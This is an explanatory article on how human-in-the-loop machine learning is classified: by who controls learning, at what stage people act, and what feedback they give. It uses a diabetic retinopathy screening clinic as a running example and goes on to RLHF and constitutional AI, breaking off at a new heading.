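# Taxonomies of human-in-the-loop machine learning: where human control is placed and how human effort is allocated

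## What does it mean to have a human in the loop?

Human-in-the-loop machine learning covers systems in which people take part in a model's training or in its decisions. In machine learning, a computer finds a pattern in examples instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand, and the resulting program is the model. People may pick the examples, label them, check the model's output, override it, or decide beforehand what the model may do. Writers have called people in all of these roles "the human in the loop".

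Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the image of the loop to early work on remotely operated machines, where the loop was literal. Sensors passed information to a controller, the controller sent instructions to motors, and a longer circuit let a human operator monitor and reprogram the whole system. A program that scores job applicants has no feedback circuit of that kind, but the phrase is now used for such programs too and has become less precise. Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition, which asks only for human input "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to a system's entire life, from requirements and design to operations and governance, which makes it hard to think of a system that wouldn't qualify.

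### How a model learns from labelled photographs

An eye clinic might screen patients with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Patients usually notice nothing in the early stages, but they can lose their sight if the damage isn't found and treated early. So the clinic photographs their retinas every year or two, and someone has to examine the photographs. The clinic decides to train a model to do part of this work, and then to screen patients with it.

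The clinic is invented, but the method is standard. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early and influential model of this type, built at Google. The researchers gathered 128,175 retinal photographs and paid 54 eye doctors, some in their last year of training, to grade the disease in each as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Each grade is a label, the answer that a person attaches to an example. The most important question in screening is whether the disease is "referable", meaning moderate or worse, or accompanied by signs of swelling at the centre of the retina.

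The model is a mathematical function that takes in the brightness of the pixels and returns a grade. Its behaviour depends on 22 million adjustable numbers called parameters. These start at random values or, as in Google's model, at values from earlier training on photographs of everyday objects. For each retinal photograph, the training program compares the model's output with the doctors' label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. With enough good labels, the model also works on photographs from outside the collection, and nobody has to write a description of a haemorrhage for it. But because the model learns from the doctors' labels, it also picks up their omissions, and Gulshan and colleagues warn that it may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss.

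For a new patient, the model's prediction is a number between 0 and 1 that the clinic reads as the probability of referable disease. The same number serves as a confidence score, with values near 0 or 1 indicating high confidence and values near 0.5 indicating low confidence. The clinic has to check against its own patients whether 0.9 corresponds to nine cases in ten.

Somebody must choose the score above which the clinic refers a patient. Gulshan and colleagues tried two such thresholds on photographs from American screening sites. With the stricter one, the model flagged 90.3% of referable cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 98.1% of the others (its specificity). With the looser one, the figures were 97.5% and 93.4%. Suppose that 80 photographs in every thousand show referable disease, roughly the rate in that test. The strict threshold then misses about eight of them and produces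 about 17 false alarms, while the loose one misses two and produces about 61. If a doctor reads everything the model flags, switching from the strict threshold to the loose one increases the doctor's reading from about 90 photographs per thousand to about 139.

### Training and use

Use, which engineers call inference or deployment, begins when the clinic stops adjusting the parameters and starts feeding in patients' photographs. A person's work in training affects every later patient, but only slightly, since each label is one among thousands. During use, a person's actions normally affect one patient. If a doctor overrules the model, it stays the same for later patients unless someone saves the correction and trains the model again.

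Often nobody retrains the model. *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, a study of a model built on photographs from Singapore's national screening programme, reports a single round of training and no retraining. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that taking the clinician out of eye-screening decisions entirely lets a service handle more patients but also cuts off the supply of feedback.

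Wilson and colleagues therefore advise readers to ask first whether "human in the loop" refers to training or to use. They accept that learning from human feedback can form a genuine loop, but point out that nobody designs such loops to provide oversight. The advice is sound, although the line between training and use is less clear over a product's lifetime. A review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers on screening, observes that makers regularly update most retinal-grading software and may change the algorithm when they do (UK NSC's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026)). A disagreement that a doctor records while using the software could become a training label for a later version.

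### Where a person can act

In the clinic, people can first exercise control by choosing the photographs. Google's researchers deliberately included more abnormal eyes than a screening service would see. Referable disease appeared in 28.1% of their development photographs, compared with 7.8% of the American test set. In Singapore, the team discarded photographs too poor to grade.

The next step is labelling. In the Singapore programme, two experienced graders labelled each eye, and a retinal specialist settled their disagreements. A person can also correct an existing label instead of starting from scratch. For one of the collections in *A Real-world Dataset and Benchmark For Foundation Model Adaptation*, a model graded photographs of 1,392 patients at a Shanghai hospital, and an ophthalmologist with over ten years' experience then reviewed the photographs, working from the model's grades.

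Once the model is in use, a doctor might have to approve its results or might only have the power to overrule them. The two jobs can look identical on a computer screen, but if the clinic requires approval, it sends out no results while the doctor is absent. If it only permits overruling, it still sends out all of them.

People can also set limits in advance, such as the referral threshold or a rule that every unreadable photograph goes to a human grader. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) counts such limits as a form of human involvement even when nobody watches individual cases, provided that someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits.

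Screening programmes combine these possibilities differently. In England a trained person grades every patient's photographs. A second grader reviews the abnormal and unreadable ones, plus a random 10% of the normal ones, and a third settles disagreements. In Scotland a program called iGradingM checks the photographs first, and people grade only those it marks as diseased or unreadable. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, the American system LumineticsCore makes the diagnosis without human oversight, and patients with referable disease go on to a specialist.

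England may still move towards the Scottish arrangement. In 2024 the committee received a proposal to replace the first human grader with software. As of May 2026 it did not recommend the change (UK NSC, 2026), although its reviewers thought some products were good enough to try out in the health service.

### Control and effort

These arrangements differ in both human control and human effort, which the phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish. Control is the power to make a particular choice in the process, such as which photograph a doctor labels, what the label is, or which result takes effect. The question "is a human in control?" can therefore be answered only for a specified choice. Effort is the amount of human work that goes into each part of the process, measured in a unit such as minutes, labels, corrections or expert readings.

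A person can contribute a great deal of effort and have very little control. The doctors who worked for Gulshan and colleagues each graded between 20 and 62,508 photographs from a collection that the researchers had put together. Even the doctor who graded the most did not choose what the model would learn from. *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model* describes an even clearer case. Its organisers assigned each photograph at random to one of 21 ophthalmologists and then passed it to others until three grades agreed, so no doctor chose which photographs to grade or could decide a label alone.

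A person can also have a lot of control with little effort. Someone may spend only an hour setting a clinic's referral threshold, but the threshold affects every patient the clinic screens afterwards.

Even a doctor with full authority to overrule the model controls only the cases that reach them. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of eye care, includes a screening service where software reads first and specialists review the positive and unreadable cases. Those specialists can cancel a false alarm, but they cannot catch a patient the software has wrongly passed as healthy, because they never see the photograph. England addresses the same weakness in its human first graders by rechecking a 10% sample of normal results. This restores some control but requires extra readings, and up to nine in ten of the normal results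 still get no second look.

The unit used to measure human effort can change the apparent size of a saving. The 54 doctors graded 9,774 photographs each on average, or about 528,000 grades in total. Assuming half a minute per grade, that is about 4,400 hours of skilled work. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 24 clinicians diagnosing another eye disease, in which AI assistance cut the initial diagnosis by 10.3 seconds per patient. A manager who counted readings would have recorded no saving, because the clinicians still read every case. In a plain count of labels, a trainee's routine grade also counts the same as a retinal specialist's ruling on a disputed eye.

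Automating one step can also shift human work to a later one. England screened just over a million people in 2020–21, with at least four photographs each, so dropping the first human reading would save a lot of work at that step. But in the one English comparison, the three products that matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease had lower specificity, so they would send more healthy eyes to the second grader. The UK NSC review found little evidence on how second graders respond to the additional referrals.

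Human effort is worth more in some places than in others. Gulshan and colleagues retrained their model on random portions of the data and found that performance levelled off at around 60,000 photographs, less than half of what they had collected. Extra grades per training photograph brought no improvement. But when the photographs set aside for tuning and measuring the model had one grade each, instead of an average of 4.5, performance fell by 36%. They concluded that additional grading should go to those photographs. This is one experiment on one disease, and they note that conditions with unambiguous signs may not need repeated grades. Still, it shows that two projects could collect the same number of labels and benefit from them very differently.

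### Why the arrangements need sorting

Baum and Laux open with two examples of a human in the loop. In the first, a learning system repeatedly asks an annotator to label the examples it is least certain about. In the second, a manager can, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator may work all day and influence every later prediction, but has no say over any particular applicant. The manager can reverse the outcome for any applicant, but may never do so, and doesn't change the model. Because "human in the loop" describes both systems, the phrase alone doesn't specify which role the person has.

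Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look good by mentioning a person without specifying what the person does. They also see a legal incentive for this vagueness. Some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a nominal human role can take a system outside those protections.

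Researchers distinguish these arrangements by several criteria. One is who controls the learning. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, separate active learning, where the system keeps control, from interactive machine learning, where user and system work more closely together, and from machine teaching, where human experts have control. Another criterion is the stage at which people act and what they supply, whether a label, a correction or a rule. Baum and Laux distinguish a necessary human role, where no decision is made without the person, from a corrective one, where the system decides by default and the person can step in. Levels of automation, an older idea from engineering, rank systems by how much the machine does alone. None of these criteria measures effort, so the clinic's doctor could be classified the same way whether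 the role takes ten minutes a week or forty hours.

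## Who controls the learning process?

The most cited taxonomy of human-in-the-loop machine learning, by Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, sorts approaches by who controls the learning, a criterion taken from Holmberg and colleagues (2020). The system has control in active learning, the human and the system share it in interactive machine learning, and a human expert has it in machine teaching. All three approaches concern training, so the taxonomy doesn't cover, for example, a doctor who approves or overrules a model's results once it is in use.

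### A round of each in the eye clinic

Suppose the clinic has a rough model, trained on a few hundred graded photographs, and 10,000 ungraded photographs. An ophthalmologist can spare a few hours a week.

Under active learning, the program runs the model on all 10,000 photographs and applies a selection rule. The simplest rule picks the photographs with scores closest to 0.5. The ophthalmologist grades twenty of these, and the program adds the grades to the training set, retrains the model, rescores the remaining 9,980 photographs and picks the next twenty. The ophthalmologist decides only the grades. Researchers call a person in this position an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers. Saying that the system is in control is shorthand, because an engineer exercised that control in advance by writing the selection rule.

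Under interactive machine learning, the ophthalmologist corrects the model's latest output, and each correction soon changes that output. The ophthalmologist opens a photograph on which the program has shaded everything the model classes as a haemorrhage. One shaded patch is an ordinary blood vessel, so the ophthalmologist paints over it to mark it as healthy. Within seconds the program updates the model and redraws the shading. The false patch is gone, but a real haemorrhage near the edge has lost its shading too, so the ophthalmologist paints that one next.

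Under machine teaching, the ophthalmologist starts with a plan. Drusen, yellowish deposits that come with age, look a lot like the fatty deposits that diabetes leaves in the retina, and the ophthalmologist suspects that the model confuses them. They search the stored photographs for clear examples of both, grade them, and perhaps add a rule of thumb about where each tends to appear. After the model is retrained, they test it on new photographs, find that it still fails on very small deposits, and look for more examples of those. They also decide when the model is good enough to stop.

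### Where the terms come from

The standard reference for active learning is Burr Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009). Active learning lets the learner pick the examples to be labelled, so it may need fewer labels. This is useful because unlabelled examples are often plentiful, while labels cost money.

Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, credit Fails and Olsen (2003) with bringing the term "interactive machine learning" into research on human-computer interaction. Fails and Olsen built Crayons, a program that let people with no machine learning experience train a classifier by painting on an image, for instance to separate a hand from the background. After each brushstroke, Crayons showed the classifier's updated output for the whole image. Most users said they were looking for the parts it had misclassified.

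For Amershi and colleagues, the defining feature is the type of update, which is rapid (the model changes at once), focused (only one aspect changes) and incremental (the change is small). They contrast this with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. When the biochemists objected that two proteins didn't belong together, the specialists recomputed the groups before the next meeting. The biochemists could influence the groups, but they couldn't try a change and see its effect immediately.

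The program also influences the person training it. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who, while training a program to recognise bowing gestures, discovered that her own bowing was less precise than she had believed. Students who used the same program to build instruments sometimes changed their goals to suit what it could learn. "Shared control" is therefore a fair description, but this influence also makes it hard to tell afterwards how much the person's own choices shaped the model.

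Machine teaching, as Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues use the term, comes largely from work at Microsoft by Simard and colleagues (2017). They wanted subject experts to be able to build models without knowing how the learning algorithm works. In their approach, the teacher needs only expertise in the task and a well-designed interface.

### The other machine teaching

Jerry Zhu, a computer scientist, uses the same name for something else. In Zhu's version (2015), the teacher already knows the target model and also knows exactly how the learner turns examples into a model. The problem is to find the cheapest training set that leads this learner to that target. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching*, write it roughly as follows:

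minimise TeachingRisk(θ) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the training set, and θ is the vector of parameters the learner derives from D. The risk is the resulting model's error, the cost might be the number of examples or the teaching time, and η is the weight given to the cost.

A small example shows how strong the assumptions are. Suppose the clinic could grade each eye by one number, the area of visible damage on a scale from 0 to 100, and everyone above 37 needed a specialist. The learner has to estimate this cut-off, which it places halfway between the highest healthy example and the lowest diseased one. A teacher who knows both the cut-off and the learner's rule needs only two examples, a healthy eye at 36.9 and a diseased eye at 37.1. An active learner that always queries the midpoint of the remaining range needs nine labels to narrow it to the same width.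 A learner that receives examples at random needs about a thousand if patients are spread evenly over the scale.

But anyone who knows the 37 could type it in and skip the training. Zhu's problem is worth solving when the teacher can't set the value directly. For example, a school might want the best exercises for teaching a student a known concept, or an attacker might want the smallest set of false examples that corrupts someone else's model. Solving it also gives theorists a lower limit on the number of examples any teacher needs.

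The shared name "machine teaching" is misleading. Simard's teacher is a human expert who doesn't need to understand the learner, while Zhu's teacher must understand it completely and can be an algorithm. Taneja and colleagues define machine teaching as an interaction between a human teacher and a machine student, then present Zhu's formula as the theory of the same subject. A reader could easily and mistakenly expect a clinic's ophthalmologist to teach a model with training sets as small as those in Zhu's theory.

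*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that illustrates this gap. In it, 800 people tried to teach a program the layout of small three-coloured maps by choosing a limited number of points on each map. The researchers had generated every map from eight labelled points that would have taught the program the map perfectly. Zhu's teacher would know that, but the participants never saw the eight points and received no explanation of the algorithm. They had to work out what made a point useful by watching the program redraw its boundaries.

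### Two neighbours outside the scheme

Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues also discuss curriculum learning and explainable AI, but they treat both separately from the three arrangements because neither determines who controls the learning process.

Curriculum learning concerns the order in which a model sees its training examples. The clinic could begin with advanced disease, where the signs are obvious, and work towards mild cases. The ophthalmologist could choose this order, or a program could sort the photographs by the model's uncertainty, so a curriculum can be used with any division of control. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of programs that learn to outline objects in images, cites an experiment by Torpey and colleagues (2026) in which finished outlines served as context for later images. Changing the order of the images changed both the accuracy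 and the number of simulated corrections, but sorting them by uncertainty didn't consistently beat a random order.

Explainable AI methods show people why a model produced a result, for example with a coloured overlay on the parts of the retina that most affected the grade. The overlay informs the ophthalmologist but doesn't let them change anything. Designers can also combine explanation with control. Taneja and colleagues' text classifier highlights the words that most affect its prediction, and the teacher then marks the words that should matter.

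### Selecting examples and steering the learner

In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, Dudley and Kristensson (2018) use a narrower test to separate active learning from interactive machine learning, based on who selects the next example. The learner selects it in active learning, and the user selects it in interactive machine learning. They allow an interactive system to suggest examples too, as long as users can still choose their own.

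It is usually easier to see who picked an example than who holds control overall, but in some systems the program and the user share the choice. Dudley and Kristensson describe ReGroup, a tool that helps people put together a group of contacts on a social network. ReGroup ranks the contacts, the user clicks on the ones who belong, and the program treats the people the user skipped as examples of non-members, though the user may hardly have noticed them. Taneja and colleagues' classifier splits the choice in much the same way, under the name of machine teaching. The program puts forward the texts that most confuse the model, and the teacher picks one of them.

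The two tests can also give opposite results. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok et al., 2019) studies a learner that chooses every query itself, which makes it active learning by Dudley and Kristensson's test. But the person answering thinks ahead and may give a false answer to steer the learner. For example, a user who dislikes a mediocre thriller might tell a film service that they like it, because they know a yes will bring up better thrillers.

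Peltola and colleagues give an example of this in which the learner picks one option from a row and asks the teacher whether it gives a reward. The option rarely does, so an honest teacher would usually answer no. A teacher who plans ahead does better to answer yes, because this makes the learner more likely to look next near the most rewarding part of the row. In simulations and a study with real users, learning improved when the teacher planned this way, and also when the learner's model of the teacher allowed for such planning.

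By the criterion of overall control, this person at least shares control and may have most of it. Peltola and colleagues call the arrangement machine teaching. If the same person answered honestly, without a plan, it would be ordinary active learning, even with the learner's code unchanged. This makes it awkward to classify systems this way, because the category can depend on what the user is thinking.

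The two tests differ less than they first appear to, since Dudley and Kristensson also appeal to control. They call the user the main driver of interactive machine learning and say that the user's control over the system's general behaviour need not be evident in every step. Their selection test still better describes what happens on the screen. The control criterion includes the user's influence on the learner's final state, but two observers could judge that influence differently.

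### Do people mind answering queries?

If the system controls the selection, the person has to answer its questions. Amershi and colleagues conclude from two studies that people aren't necessarily willing to be oracles, because users get frustrated by a long stream of questions and by their own lack of control.

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) asked 24 people to teach simple concepts to a robot called Simon. Each concept described a pair of paper shapes, one above the other. A "house", for example, was any pair with a pink triangle above a square. The participants laid out pairs of shapes and told Simon whether each was an example of the concept. They could also test Simon by asking it to classify a pair.

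Each participant taught Simon in four modes. In one, Simon asked nothing. In another, it asked for a particular pair after every label. In a third, it asked only when the person's examples had become uninformative, and in the fourth, only when the person invited a question. Participants could ignore any request and decided when each session ended.

Constant questions reduced people's sense of control. On a scale from 1 (the person had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), participants rated this mode 4.46 on average, significantly closer to Simon's end than any other mode. Some participants felt they had become peripheral, and a few said that they "turn their brain off". But 4.46 is close to the middle of the scale, and one participant liked the mode because it required no thought.

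People also preferred every mode with questions to the mode without any. They found Simon more intelligent and the teaching more enjoyable when it asked questions. They all taught the silent robot first, so practice or novelty may account for some of this, but the results give little sign that they disliked being asked. Most did want a say in the timing. When they had to choose between a robot that decided when to ask and one that waited for an invitation, two thirds chose the one that waited.

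In Cakmak and colleagues' study, letting people control when questions were asked did not clearly worsen learning. All three modes with questions led to better learning than the mode without them, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. With only 24 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

The second study is weaker support. Amershi and colleagues say, without giving figures, that Guillory and Bilmes (2011), in *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise*, had similar findings with a film recommender. The paper is mainly mathematical and sets out a method for learning what someone likes and recommending suitable films with the lowest total penalty, where every question adds to the penalty. A system built this way is therefore designed to limit its questions, however users feel about them.

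Simon's sessions also provide evidence of how people teach when they have all the control. Of the 552 possible pairs of shapes, five are enough to teach "house" exactly if they are two houses that share only the defining features and three near misses that each lack one of those features. When Simon was silent, only six of the 24 participants gave examples that ruled out every other concept. Participants also tended to overestimate what Simon had learned, which could lead them to stop too early. When Simon asked questions, they kept teaching after it had learned the concept, so the questions did not save a significant amount of time.

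### Recording control choice by choice

In Cakmak and colleagues' experiment, the person always supplied the labels and ended the session, and only the choice of examples shifted between person and robot. Calling the mode in which the robot constantly asked questions "system-controlled" would therefore be mostly inaccurate.

Sporring's objection to classifying whole applications concerns corrective segmentation, in which a program outlines an object and a person corrects the outline. The program may propose which part of an image to look at, the person then chooses where to mark it, and either may move on to another part. The process is partly active learning and partly teaching. Sporring concludes that recording who makes each choice is more informative than giving the whole application one label.

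This is the strongest objection to the three-way scheme, because who picks a region affects what the resulting data mean. Suppose the ophthalmologist corrects two haemorrhages in a photograph and leaves a third patch alone. They may agree with the model about the patch, may not have noticed it, or may have seen the error and been too busy to fix it. If the program had asked about that patch directly, the answer would have shown whether they agreed. Sporring warns that a missing correction does not necessarily mean acceptance, and a program that treats it as acceptance may train the model on its own mistakes.

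People also click in different places from the simulated users that researchers often test with. Sporring cites RClicks, a study by Antonov and colleagues (2024), who collected 475,544 real clicks and built a model of where people click. When they simulated users with this model, segmentation programs needed roughly 5 to 29% more clicks to reach a good outline than with conventional simulated clicks, so benchmarks that use the conventional clicks make the programs look better than they are.

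The table below shows who makes each choice in three tools. Crayons is Fails and Olsen's painting program. JAABA, by Kabra and colleagues (2013), learns to recognise animal behaviours in video. XpertLoop, by Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), learns from experts' corrections to outlines of organs and tumours in medical images.

| Choice | Crayons | JAABA | XpertLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which example to work on | User | User | Program, by a selection rule or at random |
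| Which region to mark | User | User, by picking a stretch of video | Expert, by choosing what to correct |
| What the label is | User | User | Expert |
| When the model updates | Program, after each brushstroke | User, on request | Program, in rounds |
| When training stops | User | User | Researchers, by the score on a test set |

Crayons and JAABA both count as interactive machine learning, but JAABA's users can finish a batch of labels before letting the model change. XpertLoop counts as active learning when a rule picks the cases, although the expert still decides which parts of each outline to redraw. The problem in the last row isn't apparent from any of the three names. XpertLoop's developers used the test score to decide when to stop, and Sporring points out that the same score then can't be an independent measure of how well the model does.

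Some software fits more than one category. In MONAI Label, a toolkit for annotating medical images, the system can choose queries and the user can choose where to click or scribble. Whether a hospital uses it for active learning depends on the setup.

One drawback of recording each choice is that the list has no obvious end. Users of Crayons controlled nearly everything in the table except the learning algorithm. Sporring reports a comparison in which ten users took between three and four minutes on average to train a good skin detector with one algorithm, and more than ten minutes with another that fitted the data faster but generalised less well. The designer's choice of algorithm affected the users' time more than many of their own choices could have. Dudley and Kristensson describe newer systems in which users also choose features or compare models, and the table would need another row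 for each of these tasks.

The three-way scheme is much shorter and works well for answering one question in the table, which is who picks the examples. Knowing the answer helps a clinic anticipate problems. An ophthalmologist who picks every photograph will probably leave gaps, as 18 of the 24 people teaching the silent robot did. One who only answers queries may lose track of what the model has learned and not notice when it goes wrong. The clinic may even need different people for the two jobs, since both require reliable grading but choosing examples also requires guessing where the model will fail.

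## At what stage do people act, and what do they supply?

Some researchers sort human involvement by the stage at which people act, and others by the kind of input they supply. An ophthalmologist who picks photographs and one who paints over a false haemorrhage both influence the learning, but at different stages and with different kinds of input.

### Sorting by stage

*A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) divides the literature into three groups, in which people improve the data, people intervene in the model's training, or engineers design a whole system around human participation. It splits the first group into preprocessing, annotation and iterative labelling, in which people repeatedly label samples that the current model fails to recognise. In the eye clinic, throwing out blurred photographs is preprocessing and grading the rest is annotation.

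The first two groups follow the order of a project, but the third doesn't. A grading tool, for example, is a system, but people use it to process data. A doctor who overrules a finished model could belong to the second group, which includes inference, or the third, which includes applications. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023) separates training from use more clearly, with four patterns for training, four for deployment and two for cooperation that can accompany either.

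Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024), in *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, place human work before, during or after learning. The three-way control scheme covers only the middle period. In their project, a pathologist corrected 19 images in which a program had coloured breast tissue by type, which helped the researchers build a better colouring model. The pathologist also marked areas for a second model to focus on when predicting the cancer's genetic subtype, but this didn't help. At a later stage, the pathologist instead assessed explanations of the second model's results, and the researchers used these assessments to find out why versions of the model failed and to choose between them.

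### Sorting by input

The clinic's ophthalmologist could supply at least eight kinds of input. A label gives the grade of disease. A demonstration is the task done from scratch, such as outlining a haemorrhage, while a correction changes an outline the model has drawn. A ranking puts several outlines in order, and a rating scores one outline out of five. An explanation gives the reason an outline is wrong. The ophthalmologist could also name a feature that matters, such as the colour of a deposit, or write a rule for future photographs.

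*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) reduces the common forms of teaching to four types. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues, 2021) uses these types to examine how the form of teaching affects what a model learns. Its running example is a warehouse robot that restocks shelves.

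| Type | What the teacher does | Number of possible answers | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstrates the task | kᵀ, for T steps with k possible actions at each | The best action at each step, if the teacher is good |
| Categorizing | Picks a label or rating from a fixed set | The size of the set, such as 2 for thumbs up or down | Whether the attempt was good overall |
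| Sorting | Puts N options in order | N!, or 2 for a pair | Which option is better, but not by how much |
| Evaluating | Marks or corrects parts of an attempt | 2ᵀ, if the teacher marks each step good or bad | Where the attempt went wrong and, from a correction, what would be better |

Cui and colleagues compare the types by information gain, the average reduction in the learner's uncertainty about its own parameters:

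information gain = H(ω) − average of H(ω | c)

Here ω stands for the parameters, c for the teacher's answer, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An answer chosen from K possibilities carries at most log₂K bits, so a choice between two options carries at most one. An ordering of four options has 24 possibilities and carries at most 4.6 bits. A ten-step demonstration with four possible actions at each step has over a million possibilities and carries at most 20 bits. A learner that could have predicted the answer gains much less than these limits.

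*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives another reason why demonstrations carry more information than comparisons. If the teacher is perfectly rational, a demonstration implies that the teacher prefers it to every alternative. In the ten-step example, that amounts to over a million comparisons, many of them redundant. Real teachers make mistakes, though. A comparison doesn't require either option to be the best possible, so Cui and colleagues point out that a learner trained on comparisons can outperform its teacher.

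The type of interaction also affects how well people teach. It can tire them or leave them unsure of their answers, and the learner may misinterpret those answers. Cui and colleagues cite work by Thomaz and colleagues (2006) in which people's ratings reflected both what a learner had just done and what they expected it to do next. But Cui and colleagues found no study that had directly traced the effect of such human factors on the trained model's performance, so their account of how interactions affect outcomes is partly a plan for future research.

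### Finer taxonomies of feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Often nobody can write a formula for the reward, so people's feedback has to take its place. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies such feedback along nine dimensions. The last column below applies them to an annotator who chooses the better of two chatbot answers.

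| Dimension | Options | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Evaluate |
| Expression | Explicit, implicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Proactive, reactive | Reactive |
| Target relation | Absolute, relative | Relative |
| Content level | Instance, feature, meta-level | Instance |
| Target actuality | Observed, hypothetical | Observed |
| Temporal granularity | State, segment, episode, entire behaviour | Episode (a whole answer) |
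| Choice set size | Binary, discrete, infinite | Binary |
| Exclusivity | Single source, mixed | Usually single |

Metz and colleagues add seven qualities of good feedback. For the person, it should be expressive and easy to give. For the interface, it should be definite (with a known degree of uncertainty) and depend little on context. For the model, it should be precise, unbiased and informative. These qualities can conflict. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be among the most consistent kinds of feedback. They expect demonstrations to vary more because a demonstrator chooses from a large range of possible actions, though this range also allows a demonstration to carry a lot of information.

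*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) builds on an earlier version of this work and uses six attributes: arity (how many items the person judges together), involvement, granularity, abstraction, explicitness and intent. The survey classifies comments in ordinary language as explicit because the person means them as feedback, while Metz and colleagues classify them as implicit because software has to interpret them before the learner can use them.

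An experiment supports recording at least one of the nine dimensions, engagement. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people in virtual reality judged how a robot moved around them. One group gave feedback when the system asked, and another gave it when they chose to. The volunteered feedback was a better guide to how safe people felt.

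### Classifying reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to train chatbots. The developer collects prompts, has the model write two answers to each, and asks annotators which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer A a score R(A). Most developers assume that the scores relate to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model:

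P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 73%. With a lead of three points, it is 95%. The training program adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. The developer may repeat the cycle with new comparisons.

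In Wu and colleagues' scheme, the annotators' work is data processing, while fitting the reward model and adjusting the chatbot are model training. Annotators teach the chatbot only indirectly. In the second phase, the reward model can score any number of answers that no person reads, and any mistake it has learned affects the chatbot's training. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons, with a method called direct preference optimization, but the annotators' job stays the same.

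The method counts as sorting when classified by input. In the formula, adding ten points to both scores leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so a comparison can't reveal whether both answers are good or both are terrible. It doesn't give the annotator's reasons either. Developers usually train the chatbot first on demonstrations (example answers to prompts), so a chatbot "trained with RLHF" has normally learned from at least two kinds of input.

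Classifying by control is harder. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues file RLHF under interactive machine learning because human feedback is an integral part of the process and actively shapes the model. That is true, but the influence of feedback doesn't establish who decides what. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), for example, the researchers picked the source documents, one language model wrote questions about them, and another wrote the pairs of answers. The annotators controlled only their judgements of those answers, and did not steer the model through rapid rounds of correction.

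This arrangement isn't interactive machine learning by Dudley and Kristensson's test of who selects the next example. It isn't active learning either, because the learner didn't pick the pairs it was least sure about. It is closest to ordinary labelling, but the developer holds most of the control, and the three-way scheme has no separate place for developers. If the developer lets the reward model select the most informative comparisons, the arrangement becomes active learning. Someone who trains a household robot by commenting whenever they like, and sees it adapt, is doing interactive machine learning. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues' classification therefore suits some forms of RLHF, but it is hard to defend for large language models, the use they mention.

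Training against written principles changes all three classifications. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, and a model applies them to criticise and compare answers, replacing many of the annotators' judgements. The stage changes because people can write the principles before the model has produced any of the answers to be judged. The input changes as well, and Metz and colleagues class principles as descriptive and hypothetical because they concern behaviour in general. Control also changes because the developers set the standard for a better answer, which in ordinary RLHF depends partly on the annotators' own views. How a principle applies to a particular answer, however, depends on the model's interpretation. A few sentences can therefore affect every comparison, but counting only the time spent writing them leaves out the work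 of checking how the model applies them.

### What each kind of input costs

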